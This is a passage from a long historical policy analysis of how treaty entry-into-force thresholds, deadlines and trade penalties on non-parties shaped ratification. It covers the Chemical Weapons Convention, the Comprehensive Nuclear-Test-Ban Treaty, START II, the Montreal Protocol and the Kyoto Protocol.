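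Without the entry-into-force date, a re-elected president with a new foreign policy team might still have won consent later in 1997 or in 1998. Helms could have held the treaty for longer with no date to embarrass the Republican leadership, but he could also have traded it for the State Department reorganisation whenever the White House was ready to agree. The date most plausibly affected the timing of the Senate's vote, and it is much harder to say whether it affected the outcome.

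A determined president can win Senate approval of a treaty without the pressure of an approaching entry-into-force date. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, within seven weeks of receiving it, although the Republican leader and the chairman of the Armed Services Committee had serious doubts. President Kennedy pressed for the treaty and accepted four safeguards to reassure them, and they allowed a prompt vote. In 1997, the White House pushed for the Chemical Weapons Convention more urgently than it had before because the date was near.

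The deadline did much less to change senators' minds. Five days before it, the chairmen of all three committees that dealt with the treaty voted against ratification, as did every member of the Republican leadership except Lott. Public opinion does not seem to have moved them either. In a February poll of 1,000 adults, 84 per cent supported the convention. An April poll produced by the treaty's opponents found disapproval, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

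Before the Senate voted on the nuclear test ban treaty, Parachini warned that it lacked both industry support and a clear entry-into-force date with penalties attached. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

### Was the deadline "artificial"?

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation dated 3 April 1997, Spring (1997) called the 29 April deadline "artificial". Spring wrote that the administration had concocted it to rush the Senate, and that the United States could ratify at any time after that date.

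The White House could not have changed the date on which the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, because that date followed from a text that more than 160 states had signed and from Hungary's decision to ratify. A state that ratified after that date could still join, and the convention would take effect for it 30 days after it deposited its ratification.

Supporters replied that joining late would be harmful, even if not disastrous. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* explains that the United States had to deposit its instrument of ratification before the convention entered into force to guarantee itself a strong role in early implementation. Members were about to choose the council, hire inspectors and settle how inspections would work. Rules made in an organisation's first months can last for decades, and American companies would have had to follow them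 if the country joined later. Lott, who had scoffed at the date, told the Senate on the day of the vote that failure to ratify would have "real and lasting consequences".

Spring's objection still has some merit. With a delay of a few months, the United States would have lost its place at the first conference and some influence, but hardly any trade. The administration spoke as though everything would be lost on 29 April, when the heaviest penalty, the ban on Schedule 2 trade, was three years away. Opponents who had read the clause could see this, and it was a respectable reason to keep bargaining. The deadline would have been harder to dismiss if the ban had started on the first day, but states might also have been slower to agree to it.

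### What moved the other states

Many states ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention just before it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It had 65 ratifications on 31 October 1996 and, according to SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, 74 on 15 April. About one state had ratified every eighteen days in that period, but thirteen more did so in the last two weeks, bringing the total to 87.

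Those thirteen were the United States and twelve states that, by Leklem's count, followed it. If both counts are right, no other state ratified between 15 April and the American deposit on the 25th, and then twelve did so in about four days. The twelve may have been waiting for the United States, or they may have left the paperwork to the last moment. These explanations are almost impossible to tell apart because the Senate also waited until the final week.

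The dates for five states that mattered to the Senate debate are more informative.

| State | Deposited its ratification | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 September 1996 | Eight weeks before Hungary |
| China | 25 April 1997 | Same day as the United States |
| Pakistan | 28 October 1997 | Six months after the start |
| Iran | 3 November 1997 | Six months after the start |
| Russia | 5 November 1997 | Six months after the start |

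India ratified the convention before its entry-into-force date was set and while the US Senate was about to reject it, so neither the countdown to that date nor the American decision can explain India's choice. India was one of the 65 states whose ratifications set the date.

Down To Earth's *Farewell to arms* (1997) reported that China had worried inspections could become a pretext for interfering in its affairs. The Standing Committee of China's legislature nevertheless approved the convention at the end of December 1996, two months after Hungary's ratification. The government then held back its instrument of ratification for almost four months and deposited it on the day Clinton deposited the American one. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2008) stressed that China had joined as an original party. This timing suggests that Beijing wanted to be ready to join by the time the convention entered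 into force but preferred not to commit itself before Washington did.

On 21 March 1997, Clinton and President Yeltsin each promised to press for ratification before 29 April. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, had not approved the convention by that date, citing financial concerns. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to destroy and little money to do it with, and the US Senate's vote did not reduce that cost.

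Pakistan had announced that it would complete its ratification but had not said when. Pakistan, Iran and Russia then ratified within nine days of one another. They may have been reacting to one another or to a common event, possibly the members' second conference that December. American membership probably made it harder for them to stay out, although six months is a long time for a direct response. Pakistan also had a rival, India, that had joined the year before.

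The killer conditions would have required China, Russia and Iran, among others, to join before the United States, but all three joined on the same day as the United States or after it. If China was waiting for the United States, the condition on China would have left each government waiting for the other. The condition on Russia would have kept the United States out until at least November 1997. The Duma would then have been deciding whether to pay for destroying the world's largest stockpile under a treaty that did not yet bind the United States.

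## The nuclear test ban treaty, and bans that took effect without the major powers

In 1997 Helms and his allies wanted the United States to stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention until certain adversaries had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains a similar condition that applies to every member. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature on 24 September 1996, but it will not enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not.

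### All 44 states

Under Article XIV, the nuclear test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has deposited a ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same 180-day and two-year periods, but it needed only 65 ratifications, from any states.

According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), Annex 2 lists states that met three criteria. Each belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996, formally took part in its session that year, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of nuclear power or research reactors. These criteria covered the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) as well as India, Israel and Pakistan.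 They also covered Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, giving each the same power as the United States to block the treaty's entry into force.

The drafters expected delay. If the treaty is not in force after three years, a majority of the states that have ratified it can call a conference on speeding up ratification, and can call further conferences in later years. But the conference decides by consensus and cannot waive the entry-into-force requirement. States cannot amend the requirement either, because the amendment procedure is available only after the treaty enters into force. The fourteenth conference was held in September 2025. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports that El Salvador asked what message participants were sending by giving speeches to a practically empty room.

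Requiring every important state to ratify before a treaty takes effect also makes penalties for non-parties useless against those states. The test ban treaty reserves executive council seats and inspector posts for members and their citizens, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But a state whose ratification is required cannot lose these by ratifying late, because the treaty cannot start without it. For the same reason, its legislature does not have to act before a set starting date.

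### Who wanted the clause, and why India objected

A state that gives up testing has good reason to want its rivals bound too. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan insisted on including every country that might develop nuclear weapons or the ability to test them. They mainly wanted to include the five declared powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* similarly reports that China demanded the inclusion of India, Israel and Pakistan, and that Russia would not join without China. The United States would have settled for the five nuclear powers and a set number of other states. Selecting states by their reactors let the drafters include India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out.

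India had campaigned for decades for a test ban as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, India proposed in January 1996 that the treaty's entry into force be linked to a timetable for disarmament. It therefore did not object in principle to strict conditions for entry into force. It also wanted the ban to cover laboratory tests and computer simulations, as Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains. The nuclear powers accepted neither proposal.

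India had nevertheless said that it would not veto the treaty and would let the states that wanted it go ahead, according to The Strategist. The final draft made that impossible, because the treaty could not take effect for anyone unless India joined. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, India refused to support the text mainly because it lacked a time-bound commitment to disarm and because India considered the entry-into-force clause unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

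The clause did not oblige India to do anything, but other governments could now blame India for holding up a treaty it had never accepted. The conferences on ratification would give them regular opportunities to do so.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could block the text there in August 1996. Australia then took the same draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists Bhutan, India and Libya as the three against. Although Australia had bypassed India's veto in Geneva, Article XIV still allowed India to block the treaty's entry into force.

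### Thirty years of ratifications

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the organisation that is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, gives the position of all 44 states.

| Position | Listed states |
|---|---|
| Ratified in 1997 | Japan, Peru |
| Ratified in 1998 | Argentina, Australia, Austria, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Ratified in 1999 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland |
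| Ratified in 2000 or 2001 | Bangladesh, Chile, Turkey, Ukraine |
| Ratified from 2003 to 2012 | Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam, Colombia, Indonesia |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew the ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Thirty-five of the 44 have therefore ratified. Sources from before November 2023 count 36, with eight missing, because they still count Russia as having ratified. Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from September 2026, also lists Indonesia as missing, but Indonesia ratified in 2012. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, which brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

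Russia ratified the CTBT on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023 (Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force*, 2025). President Putin said this corrected an imbalance with the United States, which had never ratified. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia remains a signatory.

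The ratification dates also give some evidence about the effect of deadlines. The first conference on speeding up ratification opened in Vienna on 6 October 1999, and states that had not ratified could attend only as observers. Six states ratified between 24 September and 5 October: South Korea, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Bolivia, Mexico and Romania. No other state ratified for the next four months. The conference seems to have hurried governments that had already decided to join. Any effect on hesitating states is much harder to find, and only ten more of the 44 have ratified since, including Russia.

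### The Senate rejects the treaty

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Helms, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the administration submitted changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol. In the summer of 1999, all 45 Democratic senators asked him to relent. Supporters noted that the United States would be only an observer at the Vienna conference unless it had ratified. But they did not treat the conference as a firm deadline, and Joseph Biden prepared a resolution asking for a vote by the end of March 2000.

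At the end of September, Lott unexpectedly offered a vote within days. Democrats had been demanding one and could hardly refuse, and on 1 October the two parties agreed to 14 hours of debate. Committees fitted their hearings into the following week. The debate began on 8 October, the day the Vienna conference ended, and on 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present".

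The conference therefore helped supporters argue for action, but it did not determine when the Senate voted. By missing it, the United States lost a full seat at one meeting. Senators also knew that their consent would not bring the treaty into force, because 17 other listed states had yet to ratify. The Senate, like any listed state's legislature, could block the treaty, but a state can complete a named-state threshold only after all the other listed states have ratified.

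The rushed timetable hurt the treaty's chances, though probably not enough to explain its defeat. Two weeks left no time for the kind of bargaining that had produced 28 agreed conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention. When supporters realised they would lose, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking Lott to postpone the vote, and Clinton also asked for a postponement. But this needed unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused it.

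With more time, some of those 24 Republicans might have voted for the treaty. But the other 31 Republicans needed only three more votes to defeat it, and opponents had been lining up votes for months before Lott made his offer. Lugar, who had led the Republican effort for the Chemical Weapons Convention, complained about the abrupt procedure but also opposed the test ban on its merits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Republicans mainly objected to the risk of undetected cheating and the limits on modernising American weapons. A longer debate might not have resolved either objection.

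No later president has obtained a second Senate vote on the test ban treaty. In 2009 Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but then focused on New START. Trump's first administration declined to seek Senate approval of the test ban, and Biden supported it as president without pressing the Senate to reconsider it.

### What operates without entry into force

Signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the monitoring system and promote ratification. It now has 325 staff and a yearly budget of about $139 million. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of 321 planned monitoring stations and 14 of 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases.

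Chernenko's November 2026 interview with the commission's head, Robert Floyd, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, reports that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities, the last of which was certified in December 2023, a month after Russia withdrew its ratification.

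All 188 signatories have access to the data, whether or not they have ratified. This makes the system more useful, but it also means a legislature gives up little by leaving the treaty pending. The arrangement also depends on governments continuing to pay without a binding treaty. At the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 95 per cent of the dollar portion and 93 per cent of the euro portion a year earlier.

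The most important missing part is on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

The ban on testing rests on voluntary moratoria. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. Only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in September 2017. The treaty cannot account for all of this decline, since the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. But moratoria are easier to abandon than a treaty in force. The duty not to defeat a pending treaty's purpose is a weak substitute, because a state that has ratified could reasonably argue that thirty years is an undue delay, which would end its duty.

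The American moratorium is under strain. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary soon denied any plan to resume testing. But in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated that the United States would return to testing and accused China of a secret explosion on 22 June 2020. China called the accusations "outright lies", and Yeaw dismissed the test ban as "basically a fig leaf" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

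According to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino” dacă SUA vor relua testele*, American officials put the alleged Chinese explosion at ten tonnes, a fiftieth of the smallest explosion the monitoring network can detect worldwide. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the monitoring data inconclusive and the inability to send inspectors regrettable. A lower threshold for entry into force would not have been enough to allow an inspection, because inspectors would have access to Chinese territory only if China had joined. The United States had not resumed testing by late September 2026. In November a Russian envoy said that Moscow would respond proportionately if any state did.

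### START II and legislatures that set conditions

A treaty between two states requires both to ratify it, and even that threshold can prevent it from entering into force. START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate consented to ratification in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. Under its resolution, ratifying START II did not commit the United States to accept any change to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

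The Russian Duma delayed its vote on START II for years, while relations worsened over NATO's expansion and the bombing of Iraq and Serbia. When it approved the treaty in April 2000, it barred the government from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified several agreements from 1997. One extended the deadline for START II's cuts, and others clarified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the list of its parties.

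The Senate had won the right to vote on the missile defence agreements in 1997, as part of the bargain that helped the Chemical Weapons Convention through. Many Republicans wanted to be rid of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty altogether, and Clinton never submitted the agreements for approval. The 1997 concession thus made it harder to bring START II into force. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and a day later Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

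Both legislatures had approved the treaty by large margins, but neither would accept the other's position on missile defence. A legislature can add its own threshold to the one drafters put in the text, as Helms tried to do in 1997, and it may do so after the other side has voted.

### Bans that started without the major powers

Negotiators of three later bans set a required number of ratifications, and all three treaties took effect within a few years. The table compares them with the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

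| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | Took effect | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan; China and France until 1992 |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | Any 40 | December 1997 | March 1999 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
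| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Any 30 | December 2008 | August 2010 | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 |

During the 1997 landmine negotiations, the United States proposed a much stricter entry-into-force clause, requiring sixty ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and most of the historical producers and users of mines. The other negotiators refused. China, Russia and the United States have still not joined, so the landmine ban would not be in force today under that clause.

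Members of the mine ban convention destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines and have cleared large areas of land without waiting for the United States or Russia to join. But Ukraine accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States in 2024 while it was a member. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty that takes effect quickly may not give a state enough security to stay in if its main rival has not joined.

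The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons shows the same problem more starkly. It has 75 parties, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The states whose ratifications brought the treaty into force had no nuclear weapons to give up, and nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire any. The parties agreed on a programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests, and supporters hope that the treaty will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. But no nuclear-armed state has joined since it entered into force.

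### Naming only three

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a middle course. It required ratification by its three depositaries, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and by any 40 other signatories. The treaty could not take effect without the two largest nuclear powers, but no state outside the three could block it alone. Britain ratified in November 1968. The US Senate gave its consent in March 1969, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union deposited their ratifications on the same day, which brought the treaty into force.

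The Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry-into-force clause did not require China or France to ratify, although both had already tested nuclear weapons. Neither wanted to join, and if the clause had required all five nuclear powers, the treaty would not have taken effect until 1992. If it had also named India, Israel and Pakistan, the treaty would still not be in force. West Germany and Japan, two of the countries most able to build a bomb, did not ratify until 1975 and 1976, when they were deciding whether to join a treaty already in force. About 190 states eventually became parties, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

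This approach worked because the three named states had promoted the treaty and stood to gain from it, since they could keep their weapons while other members promised not to acquire any. The test ban required the nuclear powers to give up testing, so a short list of required ratifiers would have been less reliable. The clause that the United States preferred in 1996, which required ratification by all five nuclear powers and a number of other states, would also have failed, because China and the United States have not ratified the test ban.

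### Would the test ban have fared better under another clause?

Many supporters of the test ban blame Article XIV for keeping the treaty out of force. Disarmament Diplomacy, the Acronym Institute's journal, calls it the treaty's "Achilles heel". If negotiators had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's threshold of 65 ratifications, and states had ratified when they did, Gabon's ratification on 20 September 2000 would have brought the treaty into force on 19 March 2001, with Britain, France and Russia as members. Russia could then have left only by formally withdrawing. When the United States accused Russia of low-yield tests in 2024, Britain or France could have asked for an inspection.

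Others think the clause merely revealed which states would have stayed out anyway. In 1996 the chief American negotiator said India's real motive was that it "wants to maintain the Indian nuclear weapon option", according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The senators who defeated the treaty in 1999 mostly objected to the ban itself.

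The remaining states also give reasons that have little to do with the number of ratifications. At the 2025 conference, Bjertén reports, Egypt said that calls for entry into force were not viable unless states also addressed universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined. Israel said that its ratification depended on the regional situation and on better monitoring in the Middle East, and it accused Iran of obstruction. Iran replied that Israel's nuclear weapons were the main obstacle to a regional ban. Egypt's position looks partly like hold-up, since its place on the list lets it press for something it has long wanted from Israel. If the treaty instead required a set number of ratifications from any states, Egypt would have less to bargain with, but Israel and Iran would have no obvious new reason to ratify.

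Some holdouts appeared open to joining the treaty. In September 1998, a few months after their nuclear tests, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan told the UN General Assembly that they might be ready to join by September 1999, when the first conference could meet. They were negotiating relief from sanctions at the time. Neither country signed, and the Senate's vote removed much of the pressure on them. Other events also mattered, including a war between the two countries in the summer of 1999 and a military coup in Pakistan the day before the Senate voted.

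The second explanation better accounts for the refusals, while the first clearly explains why the treaty has no legal force among the 179 states that have ratified it. It is less certain whether a better clause was available in 1996. Russia and China had insisted on including their rivals and might not have signed without that assurance. Russia might not have ratified in 2000 either, which would make the 2001 treaty considerably less valuable.

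China is the hardest case to judge. It deposited its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States, and it may be waiting for Washington again. If so, the Senate's rejection has kept two of the 44 states out, and possibly India and Pakistan as well, since India's rival China and Pakistan's rival India have not ratified. With a lower threshold, the Senate could have considered joining a treaty already in force after 2001, with inspections under way and Russia as a member. It might have viewed that treaty more favourably than the one it rejected, but it would still have had doubts about cheating and about the American arsenal.

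## Trade measures against non-parties: ozone, nuclear and shipping rules

The test ban treaty reserves some benefits for its members, but no state has lost them by staying out, because the treaty has never taken effect. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) combined an earliest starting date, a weighted threshold and a ban on trade with non-parties, and it took effect on that date. In 2009 it and its parent convention became the first treaties in UN history to achieve universal ratification, according to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*. No other treaty offers better support for using the three devices together, though governments also had other reasons to join.

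### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, aerosols and electronics, and halons, which put out fires. The original text required industrialised members to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer.

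The protocol needed eleven ratifications covering two thirds of 1986 consumption to start on 1 January 1989, and missing that date by a day would have delayed it by about three months. Article 4, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints, set out the penalties for non-parties in stages:

- Within a year of the start, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties.
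- From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-parties. A 1990 amendment extended this to all members.
- Members would list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties too.
- Members would study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

An accounting rule also discouraged members from exporting to non-parties. The protocol defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would count all 100 against its consumption limit, instead of 80.

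An industrialised state gained no extra time by joining late, because it had to meet every limit already in force. A non-party could escape the trade bans by showing that it complied with the protocol.

### The first ratifications

Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed on 21 April. The UN Environment Programme's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) then lists Norway, Sweden and Canada in June, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November. The eleventh state had ratified by mid-October, but the required share of consumption took longer to reach.

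OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 1986 consumption for the European Community and 19 countries. The United States accounts for about 32 per cent of the total and the Community for 30 per cent. These shares are slightly too high because the table omits some smaller consumers, but they show that either could probably have blocked the protocol. Without the Community, the states that had ratified by November accounted for less than two thirds of consumption. The Community and seven of its members deposited their ratifications together on 16 December, meeting the threshold with about two weeks to spare.

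Thirteen of the 29 states that ratified before the starting date did so after 15 December. They probably hurried to meet the starting date, but most belonged to the Community and had a separate reason to ratify together, since the protocol let the Community meet its consumption limits jointly only if all its members joined.

The US Senate acted quickly on the protocol without needing the pressure of a close deadline. President Reagan sent it the protocol on 21 December 1987 (Reagan Library (1987)), and it consented twelve weeks later by 83 votes to 0. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reported that the debate lasted two minutes. The protocol's starting date was then more than nine months away, and the first trade ban was almost two years away.

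The Reagan administration used the entry-into-force threshold as an argument for ratification. Levitsky (1988), in *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, told the White House that the protocol could not enter into force without the United States. A State Department memorandum added that early American ratification would encourage other essential states. After Reagan signed the instrument, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency promised to contact his counterparts in the other signatory states so that the protocol could enter into force in January (EPA's *Lee M. Thomas Statement on U.S. Ratification of the Montreal Protocol* (1988)). Being pivotal gave a willing government a reason to act early and an argument to use with other states, but the case shows little about how a threshold affects a reluctant legislature.

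### Who joined because of the trade bans?

South Korea is the clearest example of a country with a trade incentive to join the Montreal Protocol. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. The expected cost of adapting was much higher than the aid it could hope for. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in February 1992.

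The threat that mattered most to South Korea was a restriction on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which included most of its electronics. Members never imposed it, deciding in 1993 that detecting traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth. South Korea could not have known this in early 1992. The threat of a penalty can evidently work before anyone has established that the penalty is practical, although a government that doubted this one could have waited to find out.

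For other countries, the evidence is mostly the timing of their accessions. The counts below come from UNEP's list and exclude states that inherited membership from a predecessor.

| Twelve months beginning | States joining | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 19 | Ban on imports from non-parties, January 1990 |
| July 1990 | 11 | Fund for developing countries began work |
| July 1991 | 10 | List of restricted products took effect, May 1992 |
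| July 1992 | 37 | Ban on exports to non-parties, January 1993; ban on importing listed products, by May 1993 |
| July 1993 | 14 | Members dropped the idea of restricting goods merely made with CFCs |

The two years in which the most states joined were those in which a trade ban began. The export ban probably mattered most to small countries that imported all their CFCs, since no member could legally supply them after January 1993 unless they complied with the protocol. Of the 37 states that joined in 1993, 22 did so after the ban had started. If the ban prompted them to join, many governments waited until it applied instead of joining in advance.

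Other events could have produced the same pattern. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro drew attention to environmental treaties in June 1992, and members made the fund permanent that December. Most of the 37 were also small countries with little to give up.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental treaties. Each additional type of trade restriction is associated with about 15 per cent more accessions after a treaty takes effect, controlling for the treaty's age and length. Clauses that make trade easier show no such link. The 15 per cent figure is a correlation, with the same selection problem as other ratification statistics. The paper also notes that Beron and colleagues (2003) dispute that the trade clauses made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join.

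### Substitutes, industry and the fund

Cheap substitutes are the most obvious rival explanation. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year in 1987, and equipment worth $128 billion relied on them. Replacing CFCs turned out to be faster and cheaper than almost anyone expected, although industry had argued that there were no affordable alternatives. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont predicted that methods using no related chemicals would replace 32 per cent of CFCs by 2000. In 1993 it raised the forecast to 49 per cent.

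The early members ratified before they knew costs would be low, so low costs cannot fully explain their decisions. For states that joined in the 1990s, cheap substitutes made membership much less of a sacrifice. The protocol helped make those substitutes cheap, because it gave companies reason to expect a long-term market for replacements but not for CFCs.

Industry support helped most at the beginning. In October 1986, DuPont announced that it could sell alternatives to CFCs in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. The United States had also banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so its companies had already partly adjusted. This largely explains why no senator voted against the Montreal Protocol.

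China and India are the best evidence that the fund helped bring countries in. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so losing foreign suppliers and customers was less of a threat. They said they would join only if rich countries paid. In London in June 1990, the members agreed on a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Their demand looks like hold-up, though they also had a fair point that industrialised countries had caused most of the damage.

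The OECD study concludes that the fund brought in China and India, and that the trade bans then made staying out unattractive for nearly everyone else. This is plausible, but the study also states that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting. UNEP's dates show that more than two dozen did, including Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and Thailand. The fund was probably indispensable for the largest holdouts but much less important for many smaller countries, which had the ten-year delay with or without funding. South Korea later agreed not to draw on the fund.

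### A penalty eleven years away

The trade bans have since been part of a more difficult American ratification, that of the Kigali Amendment, which the protocol's members adopted in 2016. The amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. A state that has not accepted an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers. Kigali's ban on trade in HFCs with such states starts in 2033.

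American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they had invested in the next generation of coolants and hoped to sell them abroad. Roll Call's *Trump drags feet on climate treaty and Republicans aren't happy* (2019) reported industry estimates that ratifying would create more than 30,000 jobs. Even so, the first Trump administration never sent the amendment to the Senate, and it was President Biden who sent it in 2021.

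The Senate consented to the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed. Senator Robert Menendez had warned that without ratification American companies would be "locked out of export markets" (Congressional Record (2022)). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the treaty, attributed the vote to years of lobbying by companies with patented substitutes (*Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment*). Both accounts give exporters a central role, but the trade ban would not begin for another eleven years, so it cannot explain why the vote came in 2022.

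A 2020 US law already required almost the same cuts in HFCs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022) explains. Ratification therefore added little cost at home while protecting exports. Senators still attached a condition that the United States propose removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries. A treaty on a new subject would rarely be so easy to ratify, because the Senate would usually have to decide on the costs and benefits together.

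### Kyoto's threshold without a trade penalty

To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, and the ratifying countries had to account for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. It had no penalty for non-parties. The United States produced about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia about 17 per cent, so the protocol could enter into force if one of them stayed out, but not if both did.

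After President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, the treaty's entry into force depended on Russia. By 2004 the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent of the emissions, and the remaining states could not bring the total to 55 per cent without Russia or the United States.

Russia used this position to bargain. In late 2001 the other governments almost doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said this would help bring about ratification of Kyoto. The two sides might have reached the WTO agreement anyway, because both wanted it. The Duma approved the protocol that October by 334 votes to 73, and it took effect in February 2005.

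What Russia got in return for ratifying is more striking because Kyoto required so little of it. Russia's emissions had fallen sharply since 1990 with the collapse of Soviet industry, so it could meet its target without effort and sell spare permits. But those permits lost value when the United States, which would have been the largest buyer, withdrew. Delay also did Russia little harm, since Kyoto had no starting date and the first emission limits did not apply until 2008.

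As with the test ban, a trade penalty would have been useless against the pivotal state before the treaty took effect. It might have put pressure on the United States after 2005, but Europe and Japan might not have been willing to restrict trade with their most important ally. A demanding penalty might also have kept other states from ratifying.

### The nuclear suppliers and India

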